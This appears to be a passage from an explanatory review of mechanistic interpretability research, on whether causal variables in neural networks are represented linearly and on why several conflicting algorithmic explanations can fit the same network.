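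Linear maps also have a long record of success. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that used them to locate variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other areas. They know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map. But the studies they list all assumed linearity, so they could not have found one. The dilemma also affects the search for exceptions, since a success with a powerful non-linear map would convince few people.

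The best counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks add up one vector per symbol. The vector's direction identifies the symbol, and its size identifies the position. Suppose the sizes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The network then represents the sequence "a b a" as 1.01 times the direction for "a" plus 0.1 times the direction for "b". No linear subspace holds the third symbol separately, because every position uses the same directions.

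Other reported exceptions are weaker. Language models represent weekdays on a circle, which lies in a plane, so DAS can swap it using a two-dimensional subspace. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn defend a version of the linear representation hypothesis that allows features to have more than one dimension, as long as they combine by addition and scaling. White and colleagues found that non-linear probes recover sentence structure from language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. This is evidence about what the models' states contain, but not about what later layers use.

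A representation may also appear non-linear because researchers chose the wrong variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on the board game Othello and found that it represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation in the same model by describing each square as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white.

Results on the 410M Pythia model give some support for linear maps, since their IIA rises with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but can't give a formal reason for it. They also note that the linear map's IIA is sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may be learning part of the task too. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear coding, and otherwise accepting some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

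### Several algorithms in one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this without using rotations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every group of neurons.

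They tested only two candidate algorithms, and each fitted the network in several places with an IIA of 100%. When they started from parts of the network instead, they found many subnetworks that computed the right answer alone, and each of these had several valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

These explanations conflict. Two accounts of a network can both be right if one is more detailed or if they explain different behaviours, but Méloux and colleagues held both the behaviour and the level of detail fixed. The three-unit network from the dispute over dormant pathways also has conflicting explanations, since h₃ and a slanted direction that excludes it both align perfectly with the same variable.

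Such ties are more likely on a tiny task. "Exclusive or" has four possible inputs, so swapping a single variable gives only 16 pairs of base and source inputs to test, each with a true-or-false label. A task with many inputs and many possible outputs rules out far more alternatives. Wrong hypotheses don't always pass in practice, since even a powerful map failed to locate the first object in the hierarchical equality network.

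An IIA of 100% justifies saying that a subspace can serve as a location for a variable, but not that it is the only one. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do this. Those who want a single account of how the network works would need stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence.

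The best-fitting algorithm isn't always the best explanation. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality but treats one pair of different objects as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, unlike the ordinary algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the ordinary one may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network misrepresents that pair and that this causes the wrong answer. The choice between the algorithms therefore depends on simplicity and on what each explanation predicts, as well as on fit.

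Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without first choosing a candidate algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and measure how well a linear map can turn one network's states into another's. If the two networks work the same way, a network should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. A score of 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

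They tested this on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using six algorithms they had written, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On IOI, the average score was 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.73 within the Pythia family but only 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier findings that they use different circuits.

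The method could let researchers study a small model instead of a large one, but it doesn't identify the algorithm the two models share. It also measures similarity with linear maps, so two networks that store the same variables in different nonlinear ways could appear to use different algorithms.
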